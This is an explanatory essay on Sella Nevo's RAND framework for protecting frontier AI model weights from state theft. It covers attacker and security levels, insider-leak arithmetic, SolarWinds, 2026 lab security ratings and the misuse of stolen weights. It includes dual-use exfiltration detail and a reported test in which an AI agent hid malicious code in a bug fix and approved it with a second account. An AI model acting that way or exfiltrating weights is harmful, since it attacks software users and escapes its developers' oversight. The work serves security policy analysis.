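# Sella Nevo on State Theft of AI Model Weights

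## Nevo's argument and the scale it uses for attackers and defences

Sella Nevo is an information security researcher who directs the Center on AI, Security, and Technology at RAND, a US public policy research nonprofit. He came to RAND from Google. According to edX's profile *Sella Nevo*, he led the Google Research group that developed the company's worldwide flood forecasts, and he has lectured at Tel Aviv University. At RAND he ran the Meselson Center, which works on biological threats and emerging technologies. RAND built his current centre on the work of the Meselson Center and a sister unit for technology and security policy, and RAND's *Staff* page lists him as its founding director.

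Nevo argues that leading AI companies cannot yet keep the most capable governments from stealing their models, and that they need to start fixing this well before the models become dangerous. The main text behind the argument is *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), of which Nevo is the first author. His five co-authors were four RAND colleagues and Dan Lahav, who runs the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular). The six wrote more cautiously than Nevo speaks on his own, and the difference matters on some points.

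### Why the weights come first

A large AI model is essentially a file of numbers. Training on huge amounts of data adjusts the numbers until the model answers well, and their final values are the model weights. Nevo and Lahav, speaking together for SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, described them as "a very, very long series of numbers", sometimes trillions of them, that hold everything the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, given enough computing power and the architecture, which is the layout of the network that the numbers fit into. Stealing weights is a form of exfiltration, the security term for copying protected data out of the system that holds it, so the lab still has its file and may not know that anyone else has a copy.

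Labs also have source code, training data and algorithmic insights (the methods and know-how behind a model) worth stealing. Nevo and his RAND co-authors gave two reasons for starting with weights. The first is that weights are the product of all the expensive inputs. A rival who wants to reproduce them needs the chips, the data and the training methods, while a thief doesn't have to train the model, and running it costs a tiny fraction of what training did. The second is that weights are comparatively easy to guard. They fill terabytes, which makes a large copy easier to spot or block, and most people who use a model can work through an interface that resists copying instead of reading the whole file. The architecture is harder to protect because many engineers need to know it and it is small enough to memorize. Training data often comes from public sources anyway.

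Nevo also told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that weights are usually easier to secure than the code base, so an intruder who has reached the weights has probably reached the code too. There is therefore less reason to expect that a thief would still lack the architecture.

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study that Nevo co-wrote, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observed that stolen weights give a thief one working model at once, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the chips and engineers to use it. They also judged insights much harder to contain, because a short conversation can give one away. The 2024 report did not cover insights, tampering, misuse through a model's ordinary public interface, anything governments might do, or any model whose developer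 has already published the weights.

### Three premises and a conclusion

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the time, cannot at present stop the most capable states from stealing their weights.
2. Someone who steals the weights of a sufficiently capable model can do serious harm with them.
3. The protection that would stop such a state takes years to build.
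4. So labs must raise security ahead of capability, before the models that need it exist.

This is a reconstruction, and the published support for its parts comes from different people at different times.

The firmest statement about the most capable states is in the summary of the RAND report, where Nevo and his five co-authors wrote that protecting internet-connected models against the most capable attackers "is currently not feasible". This statement and a similar one in their chapter on defences concern what anyone could do with the tools of mid-2024, and are not based on an inspection of a particular lab. Nevo was slightly less firm in *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era*, a RAND question-and-answer piece from July 2026. He called it "extremely difficult" to protect massive digital systems against states that can spend billions of dollars and combine digital, physical and insider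 attacks. He added that RAND had given the US government and the labs recommendations for data centres that would withstand even those states, so he evidently thinks the problem can be solved.

Nevo's own claim about harm is stronger than the one in the report he wrote with five co-authors. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an episode by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, he said there is "almost nothing to stop an actor" from abusing a model once they have its weights. The lab's monitoring no longer applies, and a thief can train the model's refusals away. He was particularly worried about biological weapons. The report says only that someone who has the weights faces a low barrier to misusing the model's capabilities. How harmful that is depends on the model, and Nevo has been open that his concern rested on a prediction about future models.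 Interviewed about an early version of the report for VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, he was not worried about the models of the day, but he thought it "eminently plausible" that within two years models would have significant national security importance. He said the industry was "not on track" to protect them.

The figure for how long protection takes also comes from the joint summary, which says the measures needed against top attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". Five years is an example, not a calculated estimate.

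If a dangerous model is *T* years away and protection takes *L* years, work has to begin *T* − *L* years from now, which is in the past if *L* is larger than *T*. With Nevo's estimate of two years for *T* and the report's five for *L*, the work should have started three years before he spoke. Both numbers are rough, but the argument holds as long as *L* is longer than the warning a lab will get, so Nevo can make it without fearing any existing model.

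In their preface, the six authors wrote that if AI becomes rapidly more capable over the next few years, sufficient security will take investments "starting today" and well beyond the default course. They did not say which models need which protection, and they acknowledged a "lively debate" about whether some need securing at all, so citing the joint report as a demand for top-grade security on every frontier model overstates it. Writing alone in 2026, Nevo dropped the "if" and said that securing critical AI systems will matter more as they become more capable.

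### How the authors built the scale

The work took more than a year. Nevo, Lahav, Jason Matheny and two co-authors of the final report published an interim version in 2023, which listed about 40 ways to steal weights. The final report lists 38, called attack vectors, and recommends 167 measures against them.

The team interviewed 32 experts (31, by the count in the report's conclusion):

- eight senior information security staff from frontier AI companies
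- six other senior staff from those companies
- six government national security specialists in information security
- six prominent experts from the security industry
- four independent AI experts who had earlier worked at frontier AI organisations
- two specialists in insider threats

Of the 32, 18 worked or had worked at a frontier developer. That makes the sample good for learning how labs operate but weaker for learning what intelligence services can do, and the people who know most about those services' abilities are presumably the least free to discuss them.

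The authors listed an attack vector if they found evidence that someone had used it on real systems. Without such evidence, they listed it if most of the experts who commented on it called it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases outside the public record. The list includes malicious code, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, bribery and armed break-ins. Experts then rated how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average tech company with only basic security. Some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the published scores are what the authors call a conceptual "center of mass" rather than true averages.

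Each defence was placed in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack vector it counters, with adjustments after further rounds of expert comment. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes of attacker and higher for at least one of the two state-level classes, so a company that plans only for criminals would have no reason to prepare for them.

### Five classes of attacker

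The authors call the classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each class describes an operation rather than an organisation. The figures are rough upper limits. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions unchanged in 2026.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional skill | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
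| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professionals; hacker groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
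| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

In conversation, Nevo speaks more loosely of hundreds of people for OC4 and thousands for OC5. The budgets cover only a single operation. They exclude a state's existing tools, its access to communications networks and its power to give its hackers legal cover, so the dollar figures understate the gap between a criminal group and a government.

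The same government can run both OC4 and OC5 operations. The most capable countries can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but OC5 operations only rarely. Nevo compared the two to a country's army and its special operations units. Whether a lab faces an OC5 operation therefore depends on how highly some government prioritizes its weights, which is hard for outsiders to know.

OC3 combines insider threats and criminal syndicates. An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals the weights or helps a thief. An insider may have little money and no great hacking skill, but starts out past the first defences. Criminal syndicates get past those defences by other means, including zero-days, which are software or hardware flaws that an attacker knows of before the maker does, so no fix exists when the attack comes. The authors grouped insiders with syndicates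 because robust defence against either costs about the same and many of the measures overlap.

### Five levels of defence

The security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the attacker classes number for number, and each level includes everything in the levels below it.

SL1 should stop amateurs, and a company meets a good part of this standard just by using modern platforms and cloud providers. SL2 should stop most professional opportunists. It consists largely of ordinary good practice applied without gaps, plus keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. It does not cover insiders, whom the RAND authors count among the biggest risks for a system at this level.

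SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The lab cuts the number of people with access to the weights and makes them use interfaces that resist copying. To show why the number matters, Nevo supposes that a chief executive is 98 per cent sure that each of 50 employees won't leak the weights, and gives all 50 full read access. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or a little over a third. This assumes that the employees act independently. The 98 per cent is only an illustration, though Nevo doubts that any lab head could honestly claim even that much confidence.

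SL4 is meant to thwart most standard operations by states. At this level, the lab no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at critical points, so it builds limits on outgoing data into the hardware. It also uses confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a heavily protected enclave where they are processed. SL5 is meant for the top-priority operations of the top states. The weights, except for the copies that serve users, are kept on a network with no outside connection. The authors expect that labs would need help from the national security community to reach this level. They also describe SL5 less confidently, saying that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its attackers, whereas a system at any lower level "can likely thwart" them.

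The number of independent layers of defence also doubles, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer fails with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, an attacker gets through *n* layers with probability *p*ⁿ. If *p* is one half, two layers let through a quarter of attempts, four about 6 per cent and eight about 0.4 per cent. The weakness in this calculation is the assumption that failures are independent. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that layers work well against someone with one or two zero-days, but that an attacker with 50 or 100, covering many of the products a lab uses, is a very big challenge.

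### Secure against whom?

In the same interview, Nevo objects to the common question of whether a lab's weights are secure, because nothing is ever perfectly secure and so the answer is always no, which helps nobody. But spending on security raises the resources an attacker needs, which reduces the number of attackers who can succeed. The scale lets people ask which attackers a lab can stop and, separately, which it should be able to stop. A lab might stop criminals every day and still be vulnerable to a state, so calling it either "secure" or "insecure" would mislead. The scale also makes the claim about top states testable, since it now means that no frontier lab has reached SL5.

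By 2024 several labs had published policies that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities. These policies often named the kinds of attacker a model needs protection from, but lacked concrete plans for stopping them. The RAND authors also wanted labs and governments to mean the same thing when they discussed such promises. They offered the levels as a rough guide and said explicitly that they are not a compliance standard.

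A single number can hide uneven defences. Nevo calls security "roughly a weakest link kind of game", in which excellent protection against malicious code does nothing about a bribed employee, so a lab with most of the SL4 measures and one bad gap may be no better off than a lab at SL2. The top of the scale is also much less certain than the bottom. The experts largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 but disagreed widely about OC4 and OC5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo thinks known breaches have already refuted the idea that standard industry practice is enough. He finds the idea that nothing can seriously hinder such an operation overstated, because states are known to have wanted some secrets they never got. Past cases won't narrow the range of opinion much further, since many of the national security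 experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

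## Can frontier labs stop a top state?

Nevo says frontier labs can't stop a top state, at least for now, and his reasons would apply even to a careful lab. Labs run enormous systems with many weak points. States know of software flaws and spying techniques that defenders have never seen, and they can bribe or threaten the people who have access to the weights.

### Too many ways in

A system's attack surface is all the places where an intruder could enter it. A frontier lab's attack surface includes staff laptops, cloud providers, data centres and all the outside software that any of them run. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2025), a talk Nevo gave with Lahav, Lahav compared this with a much smaller target, the isolated Iranian nuclear site where the Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges. Lahav said the leading AI developers are essentially start-ups that want the whole world to have online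 access to their product.

Nevo thinks the software underneath the models makes this worse. In the podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris, he called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure", more so than other software, partly because everyone is rushing to market. Usually nobody audits the chips' firmware. Training tools depend on large collections of third-party code, and the documentation for some key tools warns that they are not meant for secure environments. In the 2025 talk, he cited a critical flaw Meta had just disclosed in its Llama Stack software, which let outsiders run malicious code on the server holding the weights. The flaw shows how insecure common tools can be, but it is weaker evidence about any given lab, which may not use Llama Stack or may run it behind other defences.

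### SolarWinds

Nevo's fullest example of a state operation is the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019. SolarWinds makes software for managing computer networks, and its customers install the updates it sends them. The intruders, probably Cozy Bear, a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service, hid a backdoor in updates that about 18,000 organisations installed. They then selected more than 200 of these organisations and put further malware on their systems. The victims included Microsoft, Cisco, the Pentagon, the US Treasury, NATO and the cybersecurity firm FireEye. The malware stayed inactive for about two weeks before contacting its operators, who then controlled every intrusion by hand. They had access for about 14 months before defenders detected them.

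The victims followed good practice by installing an update from a supplier they trusted. That is worrying for an AI lab, which has many such suppliers. Labs count on the size of the weights to make a theft visible, but over 14 months a two-terabyte file could leave at about 55 kilobytes a second, which is very little for a company that serves millions of users.

The comparison has limits. As far as is publicly known, the group took things like emails, documents and certificates. It did not have to get terabytes out of a network built to restrict outgoing data. A lab may also replace a model in less than 14 months. And one of the victims, FireEye, exposed the operation, which shows that a private company can catch a state, even if it does so late.

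### What states know first

A state with a stock of zero-days doesn't need a compromised supplier, and China has a legal means of building such a stock. According to Nevo, its Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities require any researcher or organisation with a footprint in China to report the flaws it finds to the government, with severe penalties for sharing them with almost anyone else. The government then hands the flaws to its offensive hackers. A sufficiently capable attacker can also break into the channels researchers use to report flaws to software makers, and read everyone's reports as they arrive.

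Nevo guesses that China has dozens or hundreds of zero-days but says he doesn't know the number. Outsiders can't count them, and each one loses most of its value once the maker issues a fix and customers install it. But a government that constantly receives new flaws can replace the ones it loses, so the argument doesn't depend much on the size of the stock. Lahav's figure of more than 100,000 attackers directly employed by the Chinese state is just as hard to check. It comes from people from the intelligence community whom the team interviewed.

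States have also kept whole techniques secret. Digital equipment gives off electromagnetic radiation that can reveal what it is processing. A researcher named Van Eck published this in 1985, but many governments had been using it since the Second World War, in what Nevo calls a TEMPEST attack. For four decades they could read signals that nobody else knew to block. Lahav's example was differential cryptanalysis, which attacks ciphers by tracking how small changes in a message alter its encrypted form. Academic cryptographers published it around 1990, but IBM's cipher designers and the US National Security Agency (NSA) had known of it since the 1970s.

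Nevo infers from this history that states have comparable secrets today. On stage he began to say that there "must" be some, then corrected himself to "likely", which seems right. The lead was four decades in one case and closer to 15 years in the other, and far more people outside government now look for such leaks. Academic researchers have shown, for instance, that a phone's microphone can be used to work out a password typed on a nearby computer from the sound of the keys. But the public only hears about the secrets that came out, so the known cases could understate the lead as easily as overstate it.

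### The insider sum

A state may need none of this if someone with access hands over the weights. On Nevo's figures, a chief executive who is 98 per cent sure of each of 50 employees will more likely than not have a leak, since 0.98⁵⁰ is only about 36 per cent. The result depends heavily on how many people have access:

| People with full read access | Chance that nobody leaks | Chance of at least one leak |
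|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 50 | 36% | 64% |

The risk passes 50 per cent at 35 people. To bring it down to 10 per cent with all 50, the chief executive would have to be about 99.8 per cent sure of each one.

Multiplying the chances together is correct only if employees act independently, which is doubtful because employees of the same lab face the same recruiters. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a foreign agency seriously tries to recruit the staff, that each employee would then have a 20 per cent chance of giving in, and that otherwise nobody leaks. Each employee is still 98 per cent trustworthy overall, but the chance of a leak among the 50 drops from 64 per cent to 10 per cent.

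The risk is much higher if the agency does try, which is the case Nevo is worried about. A leak is then almost certain with 50 people, and the chance is still 89 per cent with ten and 67 per cent with five. These inputs are invented, like Nevo's 98 per cent, but they show that assuming independence, as he does, can overstate the risk in general while understating it for a lab that a top state has targeted.

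The calculation also assumes that one disloyal person is enough. If a theft takes two people, the chance that at least two of the 50 are willing is about 26 per cent on Nevo's figures, and they would still have to find each other or be introduced by a foreign agency. Nevo also gives no period for the 98 per cent, though it is harder to be that sure of somebody for ten years than for a month.

### Is such a defence possible at all?

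Nevo rejects both extremes of expert opinion, that fairly standard measures would stop anyone and that nothing would seriously hinder a top state. His evidence against the first is stronger. Microsoft and FireEye presumably had better security than most companies, and Cozy Bear got into both in the SolarWinds attack. This refutes the idea that ordinary good practice is enough, but it doesn't quite refute the experts who think SL3 would be, since nobody has shown that the victims met that standard.

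States have failed to get some of the secrets they wanted, which shows, contrary to the pessimists, that some defences work. But Nevo's examples may mostly be secrets that a few officials keep on an isolated system, and these are much easier to protect than a model that serves customers all day. Nevo thinks a lab could hold off a top state with enough time, money and government help, but that none has done so yet.

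A related dispute on AI safety forums is whether it means anything to call a lab "state-proof", given that no system is proof against everything. One proposed definition is an 80 to 90 per cent chance that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would fail over two years. This is much better than the bare term because it specifies the attacker, the effort and the period, but the standard is more modest than it sounds. If the risk stays constant, a lab that meets it has a 64 to 81 per cent chance of keeping its weights secure for four years. A state that wants only one good model can also target several labs. If four labs hold comparable models and each has a 90 per cent chance of preventing theft, the chance that all four do is about 66 per cent, assuming independence.

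Measurement is the harder problem, because nobody can run a top-priority Chinese operation as a test. Any figure would be a judgement by people who know the defences better than the attackers. Anthropic says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", even for the weaker protections it has now.

### The ratings of December 2026

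On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the newspaper's sources were two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account of the same story, gives the same range.

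*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen acknowledged that better protection could slow the companies' development of new models. The article also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, who thinks the labs "could do a lot more" and that the government should make them do it.

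Nevo's argument requires only that the labs fall short of SL5, the level he said in 2025 a lab would need to be secure against China. If the ratings are right, the labs' security is worse than his argument requires. A lab at SL3 also falls short of SL4, so it can't count on stopping even a state's standard operations. The ratings describe the labs' defences and are not evidence that any state has taken a frontier model.

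Anthropic disputed how the report characterised the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. RAND also wrote the scale on which it reportedly rated the labs. It is unclear whether Nevo took part in the ratings. Faisal doesn't mention him or his centre, and in his July interview with RAND, Nevo discusses advice to labs but not ratings of them.

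The objection about access is serious, because an outside assessor can miss weaknesses as well as undisclosed controls. But Anthropic's own documents, which don't have this problem, support much the same conclusion. In February 2026 the company set out what its "ASL-3" safeguards cover. (ASL-3 is a tier in Anthropic's own safety policy and is different from RAND's SL3.) The safeguards are meant to protect the weights against most attackers, but they explicitly exclude state programmes that target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders", which means anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic wrote that stopping these attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

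RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates, so a company that doesn't claim to stop employees with access to the weights doesn't claim full SL3, which fits Rosen's description. "Out of scope" means only that Anthropic doesn't promise to stop these attackers. Some of its measures, such as requiring a second employee to approve access, would still hinder them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, kept the exclusions and went further. It said that no frontier developer, Anthropic included, can yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with novel chains of zero-days, though the company is investing heavily to get there. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), picks out the company's reasons for expecting the problem to get harder:

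- The attack surface grows as Anthropic adds computing power from providers whose security varies.
- Models are improving faster than defences are maturing.
- As the company closes off other ways of extracting a model's abilities, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

The commentary lists ten security controls from the August report, which match the ten in the February one. Anthropic may well have strengthened them in between, but readers can't tell because it redacted caveats on six of them. The August report also disclosed a breach that illustrates the point about outside providers. In April, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. The key gave them access to the unreleased Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but they never got to the weights.

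There is much less evidence about the other labs. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into the company in September. Breaking in doesn't necessarily mean reaching the weights, but this took only three people, while an OC5 operation has a thousand. The ratings don't cover Google. For Google and everyone else, the 2026 evidence amounts to Anthropic's remark about all frontier developers. Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' systems and has an obvious interest in not looking worse than they do.

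Anthropic's timetable is relevant to Nevo's point about lead times. In its roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It also considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development. On these dates, the systems could gain that capability months before the security improvements are in place. Anthropic also doesn't promise in the roadmap that the improvements, once made, would stop a state. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it had built prototypes and planned to run some systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

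### AI on both sides

Nevo's 2024 argument was about human hackers. In his July 2026 interview, he called cyberattacks the most imminent risk from AI and said there are good reasons to expect AI's cyber capabilities to be "offense-dominant" in the near term. Defenders can use the same models, but he thinks they will take time to catch up. He said models that can break into an entire business network without a skilled person directing them could become widely available within a year.

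Some later evidence supports the same conclusion. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one test 122 times on several models with internet access and their safeguards removed. According to the commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the models acted against real targets in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to hide malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, and used a second account to approve the change. This was a supply-chain attack, the same general type as SolarWinds. The agent had picked the wrong target, so its skill was not comparable to Cozy Bear's, but it also had no team of intelligence officers behind it.

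In August an open letter covered by CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) warned, with more than 100 signatories, of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. On 4 December the *New York Times* reported that US officials suspect China-linked hackers of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several government agencies. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says the affected networks included sensitive ones used by the CIA and FBI. If that is correct, organisations with far more experience of foreign spies than any AI lab have failed to keep hackers out.

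AI may also be making the RAND scale out of date, because the scale defines attackers by headcount and budget. If software can do the work of skilled hackers, an operation that took 100 people in 2024 might take ten, and a lab with the same defences could stop fewer attackers than before. Many of those defences also rely on encryption. The NSA warned in early December that mathematical discoveries by AI companies could weaken some existing encryption methods, although ynet notes that US authorities don't see an immediate or widespread threat.

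Nevo also reported progress in July, saying that RAND had "empowered key stakeholders" to make critical AI systems "more secure than they've ever been". This is compatible with his warning, since a lab can improve its security and still fall behind if attackers improve faster. But he offered no measurements, and he claimed only that RAND had helped the people responsible for these systems to secure them, not that the systems are now secure. Less than five months later, the reported ratings put two of the leading labs at least two levels below the one he has said they would need against China.

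## What stolen weights make possible, and how much protection that calls for

How much a lab's weak security matters depends on what a thief could do with the model. Nevo thinks a thief could do a great deal at very little cost.

### Expensive to train, cheap to run

In 2024 Nevo and his RAND co-authors cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a large model cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Three words make about four tokens, so a thousand words cost roughly two-thirds of a cent, which they mistakenly printed as the price of a single word. A thief could have had GPT-4 write more than 15 trillion tokens for the $78 million it cost to train.

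Both models are now old, and the figures left out staff and infrastructure. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that computing, data and labour together cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier model. The argument doesn't need a precise number, since a thief avoids the training cost whatever its size. The cost of running the model matters more, because the thief has to pay it.

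### What no longer binds a thief

Someone who steals a model's weights can get around the lab's two main restraints on users, monitoring and trained-in refusals. Monitoring happens on the lab's own computers, so it doesn't cover copies run elsewhere. The refusals come with the weights, but they are added late in training, when the model already has the knowledge to answer, and further training can undo them.

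Nevo's evidence is the first Llama model, whose weights someone posted online in 2023. He told Rodriguez and Harris that this was not a major security event, because Meta was giving the model to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish it anyway. But it showed that people who have the weights can get around refusals of this kind. Lahav made the general point in the 2025 talk with Nevo, saying that "you can't be safe if you're not secure." This is true of refusals but less true of knowledge a model never had, because if a lab managed to keep dangerous material out of the training data, a thief would have to find it somewhere else.

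Nevo worries most about biology because he thinks no other technology could currently kill as many people, though he concedes that he may be biased because much of his other work is on biosecurity. He also thinks somebody would try. Less than a month after GPT-4 came out, someone had used it to build an agent called ChaosGPT and given it the goal of destroying humanity, though it didn't get very far. He calls cyberattacks the most imminent risk, and he told RAND in July 2026 that capable models may eventually reach criminals everywhere.

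Rodriguez asked Nevo whether a stolen model would lose its value once the next generation arrived. Nevo answered that it depends on what the thief wants. Newer models erode an economic or strategic lead, although a theft might still save the thief years. But a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its maker has released a better one.

This reply works better for biology than for hacking. Defenders with newer models can find and fix the flaws that an old model can exploit, and Nevo himself expects them to catch up in time. There is no comparable way to protect people against a new pathogen in a few weeks.

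### Who would do the harm?

Nevo named terrorist organisations, rogue states and anarchistic hacker groups as likely to misuse a model. Few of them could run an OC5 operation. The states that could run one already have weapons scientists, and a model that helps a beginner may add little to what those scientists know. So if misuse is the worry, the case for stopping a top state depends on the weights later spreading from that state to somebody more reckless.

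That has happened with other stolen or secret tools. A hacking tool developed by the NSA leaked, and attackers used it in the WannaCry ransomware attack, which according to RAND infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. A model could leak from a government in the same way. But a state that has spent heavily to get the weights has good reason to keep them to itself, so further spread is plausible but far from certain. A lab concerned only with terrorists stealing the weights directly could reasonably stop at SL3 or SL4. The case for SL5 depends on the risk of onward spread or on the strategic advantage a rival state would gain.

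The objection about computing power is strong against fears of mass automation but weak against the biological case. At the 2024 price of $5 per million tokens, an agent writing 50 tokens a second all year would cost about $8,000, so 10,000 such agents would cost about $79 million a year, roughly what GPT-4 cost to train. A thief who wants a large automated workforce therefore needs a great many chips as well as the weights. But someone who wants advice on a weapon might need only a million tokens. That thief would still need a server big enough to hold the model, but not a data centre.

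Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a bigger problem for Nevo's argument. The best of them are some months behind the frontier. His reply about outdated models doesn't answer this objection, because even if a stolen model stays dangerous for years, nobody needs to steal it once an equally capable one is free. If the gap is eight months, good security delays attackers' access to a frontier model's capabilities by only that long.

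Those months can be valuable if defenders use them to fix software or tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA, but they could not justify a five-year security programme for any single model. The programme makes sense only if each new generation of models brings new dangers, giving the lab a new lead to protect. The RAND report acknowledges that securing copies of a published model is pointless. It advises developers to consider the risks before publishing one, though developers in other countries can ignore this advice.

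### How much can a model help with a weapon?

The best experimental evidence is less alarming than Nevo's examples. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The trial counts against the idea that any amateur with a chatbot could do the work in mid-2025. It doesn't rule out a modest effect, and it is weak evidence about later models or people with more training.

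Anthropic has since taken a more worried view of its own models. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), it treated that model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. That threshold covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The trial measured what novices did in a lab, so Anthropic's judgement about risk doesn't contradict it.

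RAND's own evaluations suggest that the novices' difficulty with hands-on laboratory work would matter less if machines did that work for them. Nevo said in July that models can now use cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments to order, to design and synthesise "potentially concerning products" with no human involved. Models are also getting closer to synthesising pathogens on their own.

But then the laboratory's staff can refuse an order. Nevo knows this well, having co-written a paper on how to follow up suspicious orders for synthetic DNA. His remark that "almost nothing" would stop a thief from abusing a model is about right for the model itself, but it leaves out the materials, equipment and suppliers that a weapon also requires.

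On this evidence, the danger is serious enough to plan for, but it varies a great deal from one model to another.

### Matching protection to risk

To allow for this variation, the RAND report suggests that labs might choose security measures based on each model's assessed risk, and apply them by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet. The default is important because a lab may not learn what a model can do until after training, when the weights already exist.

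Matching protection to risk is in tension with starting years early. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the US think tank the Institute for Progress, Nevo deals with this by separating development from use. He urges the government to create "optionality", meaning that the tools for SL5 should exist even if nobody deploys all of them at once. If US national security depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states tomorrow, he writes, "we'd still be years away" from being able to do it.

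He doubts that companies will pay for this themselves. A company bears only part of the harm from a theft, and if it spends heavily on security while its competitors don't, it may fall behind them. He therefore wants the White House to coordinate a programme over two to three years. It would begin with small pilot sites that run trained models. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model that turns out to be dangerous. Full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these and run them through partnerships with companies, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

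Nevo's centre has since revised part of the six authors' 2024 judgement that nobody could yet reach SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) says that SL5 facilities for running models, though not for training them, can be built today with proven technology. Such a facility would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so its designers recommend it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for public chatbots. They propose detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so much work remains before a facility could host a model.

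Others have begun work on security rules for such buildings. IAPS had found no security standard specifically for AI data centres. In May, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version of one, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, and argued that a usable standard has to take researchers' productivity into account. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft from the US standards agency, compares the threats with existing security gaps and makes basic recommendations.

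### Fewer copies, fewer readers

Labs can do much of the security work without a new building. Nevo's first recommendation in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris was to keep every copy of the weights in a central system that controls and records access. In 2024 he thought the labs hadn't fully done this, even though it sounds basic. Under SL3, researchers can't make copies of their own, and any new full copy needs approval from several people, including a key executive.

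The second step is to let fewer people read the weights. Nevo said that hundreds of employees had access even at the labs that took security most seriously. For SL3, the RAND report recommends letting at most 50 people work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. Some of the experts consulted for the report said the weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such cuts were unnecessary or unworkable.

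Better interfaces make the choice less painful. A lab can give employees a set of approved operations, or let them run any code they like on a secure server that strictly limits the rate of output. Nevo suggests a limit of 100 bits a second, since people can't usefully take in more than that.

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a full copy would take about 2,500 years at that rate. At one gigabit a second, it would take a little over two hours. But the thief may not need the full file. Models often store each weight in 16 bits and still work reasonably well with four, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size. The RAND report also mentions a looser allowance of one gigabyte a month for each researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts.

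| Limit on output | Full terabyte | Quarter-size copy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits a second | 2,500 years | 630 years |
| 1 gigabyte a month, one account | 83 years | 21 years |
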